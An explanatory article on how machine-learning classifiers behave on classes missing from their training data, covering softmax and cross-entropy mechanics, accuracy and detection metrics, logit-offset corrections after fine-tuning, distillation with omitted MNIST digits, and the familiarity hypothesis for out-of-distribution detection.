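# Classifiers trained on some classes and used on all: how they fail on unseen classes, and how to test for it

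## The problem: a classifier meets classes it was not trained on

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter sorts email into two classes, and a wildlife camera's classifier names the animal in the photo. Engineers usually build a classifier with machine learning. They collect labeled examples and adjust the numbers inside a model until its labels match the ones in the examples. These examples rarely cover every kind of input the classifier will get in use. Some animals don't appear on camera during the months of data collection, and users send a chatbot requests that its designers didn't plan for. The classifier still gives these inputs a label from its list, often with high confidence, and a test that includes only the training classes doesn't measure its error rate on other classes.

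### From input to label

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they get from input to label in a few steps. The earlier layers turn the input (the pixels of a photo, say) into a vector of numbers, the features. The last layer computes one raw number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features. Each class c has its own weight vector w_c, so its logit for input x is w_c · f(x), where f(x) stands for the features; many networks also add a constant. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

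p(c) = exp(logit of c) / (sum of exp(logit) over all the model's classes)

The results are positive and add up to one. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a classifier for cats, chickens and dogs. Logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the label is "chicken". Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. The loss is 0.37 if the photo shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. The true class's logit should rise in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit should fall in proportion to its own probability. For the chicken photo, the chicken logit should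 rise by 0.31, the cat logit should fall by 0.21 and the dog logit should fall by 0.10, all multiplied by a small step size.

Cross-entropy loss falls as the model moves probability from the other classes on the list to the right one, even after the predicted label is correct. With two classes, the loss is about 0.018 when the right logit leads by 4 and about 0.0003 when it leads by 8. If the model can classify every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its weights, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any predicted labels. The loss does not depend on inputs from outside the training data.

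Suppose a classifier with two outputs, cat and dog, is given a photo of an airplane, and the weighted sums, or logits, are 4 for cat and 0 for dog. Softmax gives cat a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 55.6, or 98%. This figure compares cat with dog on the assumption that the photo shows one or the other, and the formula has no term for the possibility that it shows neither. Softmax also depends only on the difference between the logits, not on their size, so logits of −6 and −10 also give 98% cat, although both are low.

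If the model had a third output, for airplane, with a logit of 7, airplane would get about 95% and cat about 5%. If that logit were −3, cat would keep its 98%. The model therefore needs an output for the right class to answer correctly, but having one doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Absent classes and novel classes

An unseen class is one the model was not trained on. It can be either absent or novel, and the two cases call for different measurements and remedies. The output space is the full set of classes that users expect the classifier to handle. The training classes are those with examples in the training data under discussion. An absent class has an output but no examples in those data. A novel class has no output, so every label the model can give is wrong.

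Training data most often lacks some classes in fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large, general dataset and training it further on a smaller, more specific one. *Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a camera trap that moves to a new site. Its owners fine-tune the species classifier on pictures from that site, but a rare species may not appear while they are collecting pictures, because of the season or a migration. The classifier still has an output for that species and will have to recognize it later. In the paper's other, higher-stakes example, a biologist fine-tunes a general image classifier on some non-toxic plants and then uses it in the wild, where it will probably label similar-looking toxic plants as non-toxic.

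A class can be absent from some of a model's training data or from all of it. The camera's missing species had plenty of examples in the original training data and none in the fine-tuning set, so the network may still retain useful information about it. Other classes have no examples in any of the training data. When developers know such a class exists, *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as zero-shot learning, in which the model must rely on a description of the class or other outside knowledge about it.

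Novel classes can appear without any fine-tuning. In an example from Costache and colleagues, a chatbot that sorts requests into "book flight" and "check weather" will eventually get a request to play music. A news classifier from before December 2019 has no category for the COVID-19 pandemic. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The best a model can do with such inputs is decline to answer, which a plain softmax classifier cannot do.

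### Kinds of shift

Both situations are cases of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A semantic shift introduces new classes, while a covariate shift changes the appearance of existing ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photos and then has to label cartoons. A good model should cope with this, because the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but it should withhold the label when the class is new. The two shifts often occur together, as when the camera trap at its new site photographs both unfamiliar backgrounds and species missing from the training data.

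Statisticians have standard corrections for some shifts, but these fail for classes absent from training. If a class is more common in use than in training, one can weight each of its training examples by the ratio of the new frequency to the old. For an absent class, the old frequency is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and there are no examples to weight.

Unseen classes also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. For a cat-dog classifier, a fox is a near unseen class and an airplane is a far one. Toxic plants that look like harmless ones are also near, while a selfie among food pictures is far. The boundary between near and far is not sharp, and it depends on the training classes, so an airplane would be near for a classifier of helicopters and gliders. Performance measured on far classes should not be taken as performance on near classes.

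### Measuring accuracy: Acc(A/B)

Accuracy is ambiguous when some classes have no training examples, because it depends on which classes the test inputs come from and which labels the model may choose. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) specifies both with the notation Acc(A/B), the share of inputs from classes A that the model labels correctly when it picks the highest logit among classes B. If S is the set of training classes, U the set of absent classes, and Y the two combined, then Acc(S/Y) and Acc(U/Y) are the accuracies on training and absent classes in normal use, when the model can choose any label. Acc(U/U) is the accuracy on absent classes when the model can choose only absent-class labels.

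Suppose a model has outputs for cat, dog, airplane and car, but was trained only on photos of cats and dogs. Given a photo of an airplane, it produces logits of 4 for cat, 0 for dog, 3 for airplane and 1 for car. Cat has the highest logit overall, so the photo counts as an error in Acc(U/Y). Airplane has the highest logit among the absent classes, so the same photo counts as correct in Acc(U/U). Removing wrong labels from the choices can't make a correct prediction wrong, so Acc(U/U) is always at least as high as Acc(U/Y). A large gap shows that the model can tell the absent classes apart but misclassifies many of their examples as training classes.

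Mai and colleagues started from image classifiers that had learned from ordinary photos, and fine-tuned them on half of the classes in two collections of other pictures: sketches in one, renditions such as paintings and cartoons in the other. They then tested on all the classes. These are the averages over the two collections:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training classes, Acc(S/Y) | 23.5% | 81.3% |
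| Absent classes, Acc(U/Y) | 23.8% | 3.5% |
| All classes, Acc(Y/Y) | 23.6% | 43.3% |

Someone who looked only at the bottom row would have seen accuracy nearly double. On half the classes the model had become almost useless.

### Measuring detection: AUROC and the false-alarm rate

A classifier's accuracy on novel classes is zero by definition, so researchers instead measure whether the model's internal numbers differ on such inputs. They compute a detection score for each input and flag the input as novel if the score falls on one side of a threshold. The simplest such score is the highest softmax probability.

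AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates a score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a random unseen-class input as less familiar than a random training-class input. Suppose three training-class photos have familiarity scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unseen-class photos have scores of 0.98 and 0.60. The photo at 0.60 ranks below all three training-class photos and the one at 0.98 ranks below only one, so four of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Swapping which group is called "positive" doesn't change the AUROC if the sign of the score is also reversed, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) shows algebraically.

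The choice of which inputs count as positive matters a great deal for the other common measure, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. This measure treats unseen-class inputs as positive. The threshold is set to flag 95% of them, and the false-alarm rate is the share of training-class inputs that it also flags. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the opposite convention. Its threshold accepts 95% of training-class inputs, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen-class inputs that it also accepts. A result of 20% means that a fifth of training-class inputs go to needless review under the first convention, but that a fifth of unseen-class inputs are accepted under the second. The two figures come from different thresholds, and neither can be calculated from the other.

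AUROC and these rates don't depend on how common unseen classes are in use, so they can be misleading. According to *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), testers usually put equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the test set. Real traffic is seldom so balanced. If one input in a thousand comes from an unseen class, a detector that catches 95% of such inputs with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 50 false alarms for each real catch.

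### From the closed world to open-set recognition

For most of its history, machine learning has worked under the closed-world assumption that every input in use belongs to one of the training classes. Some classifiers could decline to answer, an idea that *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) traces to Chow, who derived the best thresholds for rejecting inputs in the ambiguous region between known classes. Rejecting these inputs helps with a photo that might be a cat or a dog, but it does little for an input far from both, since many classifiers become more confident the further an input lies from the boundary between classes. Face recognition had come closer to the problem of unseen classes, because a face at a security gate may match nobody on the watch list, and evaluators already required a minimum score before accepting a match.

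In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave what they believed was the first formal definition of the problem outside evaluation protocols. Their example is a classifier that learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. It labels everything on the dog side as a dog, however far from the dogs in the training data, so it can label a raccoon as a dog too. Open-space risk measures this problem as the fraction of the space labelled as a known class that lies far from the training examples, which is close to one for a flat boundary. They define open-set recognition as finding a classifier that keeps both open-space risk and training error low.

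The obvious alternative is to add an output for "none of these" and train it on a large assortment of other things. Scheirer and colleagues grant that this works when the assortment is a good sample of what the classifier will meet. They doubt that it ever can be, and quote an earlier paper by Zhou and Huang, which says that "each negative example is negative in its own way". They also required that any evaluation include some classes that the developers kept out of training.

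Deep-learning researchers took up the same problem a few years later under a different name, "out-of-distribution detection". According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 *Baseline* paper coined the term and turned existing datasets into tests for the problem, which made results much easier to compare. Yang and colleagues regard the two names as generally interchangeable for classification tasks. Most of this work has been on images. In 2025, Costache and colleagues could find no earlier survey of the problem for text, although text classifiers constantly receive new topics and new kinds of request.

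## What training does to the outputs of absent classes

In the experiment by Mai and colleagues, fine-tuning on half of the classes cut accuracy on the other half from 23.8% to 3.5%. Much of this drop occurs because training with cross-entropy loss lowers the logit of any class that has no examples. If the model can still tell the absent classes apart, adding the same number to all their logits restores much of the lost accuracy.

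### How training lowers an absent class's logit

With the softmax written out, the cross-entropy loss for one example whose true class is y is:

loss = log(sum of exp(logit) over all classes) − (logit of y)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class c is p(c) − 1 if c is the true class and p(c) otherwise. A training step moves each logit opposite to its derivative, so only the true class's logit rises. An absent class is never the true class, so no training example raises its logit.

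Suppose a model has outputs for cat, dog and airplane, but trains only on photos that alternate between cats and dogs. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each logit is a trainable constant that doesn't depend on the photo, starts at zero and is updated with a step size of 1.

| | Cat | Dog | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a cat photo | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
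| After a dog photo | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| After a second cat photo | 0.75 | −0.03 | −0.72 |
| After a second dog photo | 0.16 | 0.70 | −0.86 |

The cat and dog logits go up and down, while the airplane logit only falls, by 0.33, 0.21, 0.18 and then 0.14. Each drop equals the airplane's current probability, so the drops shrink as that probability does. Once the airplane logit is 10 below the highest one, its probability is under 0.00005 and further training hardly changes it. Training therefore leaves an absent class's logit a finite distance below the others, which is why adding a moderate constant to it later can close the gap.

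In a real network the logit is w_c · f(x), and the push changes the weight vector w_c. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, write out this update for federated learning, in which many devices or institutions each train a shared model on their own data. A specialized hospital, for example, has records of only some of the diseases that the shared model should recognize. For a class the hospital never sees, each training example subtracts a small multiple of its own features from the weight vector:

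new w_c = w_c − (step size) × p(c) × f(x)

A class with examples also has a term that pulls its weight vector towards that class's features, but this term is zero for an absent class. Li and colleagues point out that the weights of absent classes become less accurate as training goes on, and they modify the softmax to limit how much those weights can change.

The subtraction also affects inputs that the model did not train on. For a new airplane photo x′, the airplane logit falls by (step size) × p(c) × f(x) · f(x′). In many networks, the last hidden layer replaces negative values with zero, so this dot product can't be negative. As long as the features stay fixed, training on each cat photo therefore lowers the airplane logit for airplane photos too, or leaves it unchanged.

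### Outputs trained from scratch and pre-trained outputs

If car is a second absent class, one training step on a cat photo changes the airplane logit minus the car logit on a later photo x′ by (step size) × (p(car) − p(airplane)) × f(x) · f(x′). When both probabilities are small, the change is close to zero. The two logits fall by nearly the same amount, so whichever was higher usually stays higher.

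How useful that is depends on where the weights came from. In a network trained from scratch, the airplane and car weights start as random numbers, and training only subtracts cat and dog features from them. Neither set of weights contains any information about airplanes or cars, so raising both logits would replace the wrong answer "cat" with an arbitrary choice between the two labels. In a pre-trained network, earlier training on photos of airplanes has aligned the airplane weights with airplane features. Fine-tuning on cats and dogs lowers the airplane logit but leaves most of that alignment in place. Replacing the last layer with a new, random one before fine-tuning removes the alignment, however good the pre-trained features are.

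Mai and colleagues checked this on real networks by comparing the relationships among the classes' weight vectors before and after fine-tuning. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, these relationships scored 0.999 for the absent classes and 0.969 for the fine-tuning classes on their sketches and renditions. The updates to the absent classes' weights all pointed in nearly the same direction.

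### What fine-tuning damaged, and what it improved

Their main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network pre-trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photos. They fine-tuned all its weights on 100 of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R (the renditions) and 500 of the 1,000 in ImageNet-S (the sketches), chosen at random. They repeated the experiments on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, and on eight datasets from VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks. For VTAB they started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

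A drop in absent-class accuracy could come from worse features, confusion among the absent classes, or a bias towards the training classes. One study tested the features alone, without the output weights. It averaged the feature vectors of each class over some labeled pictures kept out of training, then gave each test picture the label of the closest average. With every class available as an answer, fine-tuning raised accuracy on absent classes from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet collections and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home, which suggests that it had not spoiled the features for those classes.

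To separate the other two explanations, they split the softmax probability of an absent class into two factors:

p(c) = p(any absent class) × p(c, given that it is an absent class)

In the earlier example, a model trained on cats and dogs gives an airplane photo logits of 4 for cat, 0 for dog, 3 for airplane and 1 for car. The two absent classes, airplane and car, together get a probability of 0.29. Airplane gets 0.88 of that share, which gives it a probability of 0.26. The model ranks the two absent classes correctly but still predicts "cat", which has a probability of 0.70.

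This happened on a large scale with the sketches. With all labels available, accuracy on absent classes, Acc(U/Y), fell from 23.4% to 5.3%, but with only the absent labels available, Acc(U/U) rose from 29.6% to 55.2%. The network had become much better at telling sketches from absent classes apart, even though it rarely gave them the right label when all labels were available.

The gap between the two groups of logits comes partly from the lengths of the weight vectors. The fine-tuning classes' vectors grew much longer than those of the absent classes, which inflates the fine-tuning classes' logits. But when Mai and colleagues rescaled all the weight vectors to the same length, absent-class accuracy only rose from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet collections, and from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home. The angle between the weights and the features also matters, so rescaling the weights isn't enough.

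It is less obvious why features should improve for classes with no examples. The paper offers an explanation for a simplified network whose features are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Ux. One training step then changes the features of any input x by

−(step size / N) × sum over the N training examples of g_i × (x_i · x)

where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training example x_i. The dot product x_i · x is large when the two inputs are similar, so the features of an absent-class input move along with those of the training inputs it most resembles. If turning a photo into a sketch changes foxes in much the same way as dogs, then a correction learned from sketches of dogs also helps with foxes. The researchers illustrated this with four classes of points in two dimensions. They trained on two of the classes, and the other two moved with their nearest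 neighbors. They call the account preliminary, and it depends on the assumption that the change of style affects similar classes similarly.

### Adding a constant to the absent logits

If the absent logits are too low by about the same amount, the obvious fix is to add one constant to all of them and then pick the highest logit as usual. Chao and colleagues proposed this correction in 2016 for zero-shot learning. In the airplane example, any constant above 1 changes the answer from "cat" to "airplane". If the constant is too large, the classifier will also label cats as airplanes.

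Choosing the constant is difficult without examples of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues tried two ways. One uses the average logit gap. They observed that, before fine-tuning, the logits of wrong classes are about equally high in the training and absent groups, so they treat any difference that appears afterwards as bias. For each fine-tuning picture, they subtract the average logit of the absent classes from the average logit of the wrong training classes, then average these gaps over all the pictures. If a cat photo gives logits of 2 for dog, the only other training class, and −3 and −5 for the absent classes airplane and car, its gap is 2 − (−4) = 6.

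Pseudo cross-validation instead recreates the problem inside the fine-tuning data. The researchers held out some pictures, split the training classes into two groups, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on one group only. They then found the constant that balanced accuracy between the two groups on the held-out pictures. They did this for three different splits and applied the resulting constant to the model fine-tuned on all the training classes.

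For comparison, they also chose a constant on the test data themselves, to find the best overall accuracy that any constant could give. These are the averages for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S:

| | Training classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no correction | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| Average logit gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| Pseudo cross-validation | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
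| Constant tuned on test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuned on examples of all classes | 72.4% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The constant tuned on test data gives lower absent-class accuracy than pseudo cross-validation because it maximizes accuracy over all classes. Pseudo cross-validation picks a larger constant, which loses more accuracy on the training classes than it gains on the absent ones. The bottom row shows that a model trained on pictures of every class has overall accuracy 10 points higher than the best possible constant gives.

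Neither method of choosing the constant is reliable everywhere. On Office-Home, pseudo cross-validation raised overall accuracy from 53.5% to 72.2%, close to the best possible 72.7%, while the average logit gap reached only 65.0%. On VTAB, pseudo cross-validation overcorrected, cutting accuracy on the training classes from 86.4% to 47.1% and overall accuracy from the uncorrected model's 62.8% to 57.4%. The average logit gap improved average overall accuracy on all three benchmarks, so it is the safer choice when there is no way to check the result.

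### The seen-unseen accuracy curve

A single pair of accuracies, one for training classes and one for absent classes, depends both on how well the model separates the classes and on how its logits are balanced between the two groups. The seen-unseen curve removes the effect of that balance. The tester adds a constant to the absent-class logits, varies it from very negative to very positive, and plots accuracy on the training classes against accuracy on the absent classes. At the negative end, the model never predicts an absent label, so absent-class accuracy is zero and training-class accuracy equals Acc(S/S), the accuracy with only training labels to choose from. At the positive end, training-class accuracy is zero and absent-class accuracy equals Acc(U/U). The area under the curve is close to 1 only if the model does well on both groups at the same value of the constant.

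On the ImageNet collections, fine-tuning raised this area from 0.083 to 0.439, even though uncorrected accuracy on absent classes collapsed. The area also rose from 0.444 to 0.586 on VTAB and from 0.499 to 0.632 on Office-Home. It measures potential performance, since a user has to pick one constant and may pick a poor one. Computing it also requires labeled examples of the absent classes, so it is useful for testing but can't guide the correction.

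### Forgetting, or a low logit?

Tu and colleagues had studied the same problem a year earlier and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. When they fine-tuned on 30 of the 65 Office-Home classes, average accuracy on the other 35 fell from 65.7% to 22.4%. They attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what a network learned from old data. Their evidence was that the features collapsed into fewer dimensions during fine-tuning.

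Their remedies therefore change the training. Freezing the last layer's weights, so that fine-tuning cannot lower the absent logits through them, raised accuracy on the absent classes to 43.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's relative probabilities among the absent classes raised it further, to 57.4%. They also devised a training procedure that repeatedly leaves out a few of the training classes, computes a separate update for each reduced set, and averages the updates. The averaging is meant to cancel out biases towards particular classes while keeping the adaptation to the new visual style, which every update shares. With extra penalties that preserve the variety of the features and the absent-class probabilities, this method reached 66.5% accuracy on the absent classes and 72.0% overall.

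An ordinary fine-tuned model with a constant from pseudo cross-validation scored 63.1% and 72.2% on the same benchmark. Adding one number after training can therefore match an elaborate training method, which is strong evidence that, on Office-Home, most of the lost ability was still in the network.

The two groups also disagree about freezing the last layer. Mai and colleagues found that it gave worse features than ordinary fine-tuning. With the nearest-average test, absent-class accuracy on the ImageNet collections was 36.3% with a frozen last layer and 50.5% without. They hypothesize that lowering the absent classes' logits reduces the loss in either case, but that when the output weights can't change, training has to lower those logits by altering the features, which does more harm. Both findings can be true, because freezing helps a model that will be used without a correction but hurts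 one that will be corrected afterwards.

But some of the earlier results do look like real forgetting. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on one VTAB task and tested it on others, using output weights that CLIP computes from the names of those tasks' classes. Accuracy fell, and it fell more on tasks that resembled the fine-tuning task. Damaged features can explain this drop, but low logits relative to the fine-tuning classes can't, because those classes weren't among the available labels.

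The other exception is iWildCam, the most realistic benchmark, a collection of camera-trap pictures in which some species are absent for natural reasons. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on each location's earlier pictures and tested on its later ones. Acc(U/U) fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, the area under the seen-unseen curve fell from 0.156 to 0.130, and Acc(U/Y) fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. No constant can fully restore the original model's ability here, because the ranking among the absent species got worse.

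Even the gain on the training species is doubtful. In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, fine-tuning raised accuracy on these species from 35.7% to 51.1%. Deleting the absent species from the original model's list of labels raised it further, to 58.4%, while the fine-tuned model reached only 52.7% with the same labels deleted. The improvement from fine-tuning therefore came from no longer predicting the absent species, and recognition of the training species had, if anything, declined. Mai and colleagues attribute the poor result to seasons and migration, which change even the pictures of a single species between the training and test periods. Any classifier used after its data collection ends will have this problem to some degree, so the favorable results from randomly chosen classes may be too optimistic for actual use.

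Fine-tuning is most worrying when the absent classes closely resemble the training classes and mistakes are dangerous. Tu and colleagues chose six pairs of look-alike fungi, one species in each pair toxic and the other not, and fine-tuned CLIP on only the non-toxic species. The share of toxic specimens it labeled as non-toxic rose from 46.7% to 96.7%, while its accuracy on the non-toxic species rose from 23.3% to 63.3%. With their own training method, the share of toxic specimens labeled as non-toxic was still 83.3%. The test is small and deliberately extreme, but it shows that accuracy on the training classes can rise while dangerous errors double.

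### Limits of the correction

Mai and colleagues got their results mainly with stochastic gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every weight. With it, the benefits held up under large changes in step size and other settings. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which choose a separate step size for each weight, gave similar results when the steps were small enough and clearly worse ones otherwise. This limit is important outside image classification because engineers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative.

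When the researchers fine-tuned on sketches of 118 dog breeds and tested on everything else, the area under the seen-unseen curve grew less than it did with randomly chosen classes, evidently because adapting to sketches of dogs helps less with sketches of televisions and trucks. Improvements were also smaller with very few fine-tuning classes, especially on Office-Home. On some datasets, the ranking among absent classes became slightly worse, with Acc(U/U) falling from 53.9% to 50.7% on pictures of textures and from 74.1% to 71.4% on flowers.

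The size of the original collapse varies with the network. On the sketches, ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches, lost much less than ResNet-50. Its absent-class accuracy fell from 21.9% to 19.3%, while ResNet-50's fell to 5.3%. Testing one architecture therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss in another.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked how the damage develops by measuring the model after every pass through the training data. In the first passes, the model's confidence came to match its accuracy better, especially on unseen classes. After that, its confidence became less reliable and its logits kept moving away from the original model's, while accuracy on unseen classes changed only gradually. In the later passes, accuracy on unseen classes declined while accuracy on the training classes barely changed.

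In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. They fine-tuned detectors on narrow sets of classes and tested them on 21,861 objects from other classes that pre-training had covered. For one detector, OWLv2, a combined score for boxing and naming those objects fell from 55.6 to 7.2 out of 100. OWLv2 still drew a box around about three quarters of the objects, so most of the loss was in the naming, where a logit correction might help.

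Bui and colleagues argue that rescaling the scores does not restore the missing boxes, because a detector keeps only a fixed number of its highest-scoring candidate boxes, and rescaling that preserves their order leaves the same ones at the top. Under a stricter standard for how closely a box must fit, the share of objects with a box fell from 90.1% to 37.8%, and about half of that loss came from boxes that had moved. They also found that only classes the pre-trained model had learned lost boxes, which fits forgetting better than a general bias. Their repair mixes a quarter of the pre-trained network's state back into the fine-tuned one. This recovered some of the boxes in every case they tried and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning classes by at most 2.5 points.

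Choosing the constant is one weakness of the correction, but it may be easier with some data from actual use. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) adds a constant to the logit of detectors that separate AI-generated images from real ones, after a change in the data has biased their outputs. It sets the constant from a handful of labeled examples or, without labels, from the way the logits cluster. The detectors are trained on examples of both classes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to absent classes.

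### Omitted digits

A student network can learn a class without any examples of it if it trains on another network's outputs. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, a method they called distillation. To raise the small probabilities, they divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. If two logits are 10 and 0, the lower one gets a probability of 0.00005 with an ordinary softmax and 0.38 at a temperature of 20.

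"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 with distillation from the large network. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The small network made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it still labeled about 87% of the 3s correctly. Most of the errors occurred because the constant that the network adds to the logit for 3 was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, with 14 on the 3s. The small network then classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly, although its training images had included none.

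In a harsher version, they distilled with only 7s and 8s. Those digits make up about a fifth of the test images, so a network that recognized only them would have an error rate of about 80%. The small network's error rate was 47.3%. Lowering the constants for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced it to 13.2%, even though the other eight digits had been missing from the distillation images. The researchers chose both adjustments to give the best result on the test images, so the corrected error rates, like those from the test-tuned constant in the later fine-tuning work, show what a correction can achieve with ideal information.

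Distillation can teach a student about a class absent from its training images because the teacher's target for that class is above zero. The derivative of the loss for each logit is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. With ordinary labels, the target for an absent class is always zero, so training can only push its logit down. In distillation, if a certain 2 looks a little like a 3, the teacher may give class 3 a softened probability of 0.08. If the student gives it 0.03, training pushes the student's logit for 3 up. Over thousands of images, the student's output for 3 comes to respond to the strokes that make a digit look like a 3. The output remains too low overall because no image in the set has 3 as its most likely class.

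*MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, a small online reproduction, got 91.9% of the test 3s right before a correction and 97.8% after it, in a single run. It set the constant without tuning on test images, by raising the logit for 3 until the average probability of that class over a sample of training images matched the share of 3s in the full training set, about 10%. Someone who knows roughly how common an absent class is, and has unlabeled data with the natural mix of classes, could use the same method.

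The teacher in these experiments had trained on thousands of 3s, and its probabilities passed part of what it had learned to the student. The experiments therefore don't show that a network can learn an unseen digit from ordinary labels. Removing a class's examples from a student's data doesn't make the class absent if the targets come from a model that trained on it.

### Training on other outputs

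Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, removed even the teacher's digit probabilities from the student's training. They built an MNIST network with ten digit outputs and three extra outputs that had no meaning, and trained a teacher on the digits with a loss that left out the extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It still labeled more than half of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

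The extra outputs and the digit outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Training the student to match the teacher's extra outputs moves its hidden layers toward the teacher's, while its digit weights keep the values from which the teacher's training started. The new features therefore fit the old weights well enough to classify digits. The effect disappeared when the student started from different weights than the teacher. The researchers also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs.

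If the features are held fixed, as they were in the gradient calculation for absent classes, an absent class's logit can only fall. In the MNIST experiment the features changed, and accuracy on ten outputs rose even though no loss acted on those outputs. The same mechanism is present in the fine-tuning experiments, where the features of absent classes improved on sketches but got worse on camera-trap pictures.

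## How a network processes an input from an unseen class

A cat-dog classifier runs the same computation on a photo of a fox as on any other photo. On average, its features respond more weakly to photos from unseen classes than to photos of cats and dogs, and its confidence is lower. The label it assigns also matches that of the most similar training example more often than chance would explain. All these patterns have exceptions, and for some unseen classes almost every photo is an exception.

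### Features respond to what separates the training classes

Training changes the features only in ways that lower the loss. A feature that responds to long muzzles helps to separate dogs from cats, so training strengthens it. Reddish fur occurs in both animals, so a feature that responds to it does little to lower the loss. Training may leave such a feature in place, especially in a pre-trained network, but may also weaken or remove it. A fox's red coat may therefore have little effect on the feature vector, while its muzzle produces a strong response.

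Measurements that people choose in advance don't have this weakness. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives the example of a classic set of iris measurements. The species setosa has much shorter petals than the other two, so it stands out on a plot of petal length even if the training data contain only the others. Petal length is in the data whether or not it separates the training species, whereas a neural network learns what to measure from the training classes.

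Many methods for flagging unseen classes use the highest logit as a familiarity score. The familiarity hypothesis is that this works mainly because the image lacks features of the known classes, not because the network detects new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of features, so an object that activates fewer of the positively weighted features gets a lower logit.

Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photos, and tested on all ten. Images from the training classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, compared with about 6 for images from the other four classes.

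They then checked whether the missing activity came from the object or the background. They trained a network on eight object classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and used seven others, including cats, cars and bottles, as unseen classes. They blurred the object in training-class images to find which features depended on it. For each unseen-class image, they compared each feature's contribution to the predicted class's logit with its average contribution for that class.

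In the image with the lowest score, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that become more active when the object is missing, and count against the class, accounted for another 1.1, and all other object-related features together accounted for less than 0.2. Across the 857 unseen-class images, the features that normally respond to the object explained nearly all the variation in the score. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, although blurring can miss features that respond only to an object's shape, because it leaves the outline intact.

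In the same experiment, the pattern did not hold for the unseen-class images with the highest logits, where the familiar features were more active than in an average training-class image. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse unseen classes with very similar training classes at high confidence. For example, a fox that activates most of the dog features could easily be classified as a dog with high confidence.

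If an object looks unfamiliar to a network because it lacks expected features, then hiding part of a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar too. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred objects from the training classes but not those from unseen classes, the AUROC of the highest logit fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. They also expect this score to fail when a picture contains both a familiar and an unfamiliar object, because the familiar one supplies all the expected features. For example, a network trained on dogs but not foxes would score a photo of both like an ordinary photo of a dog.

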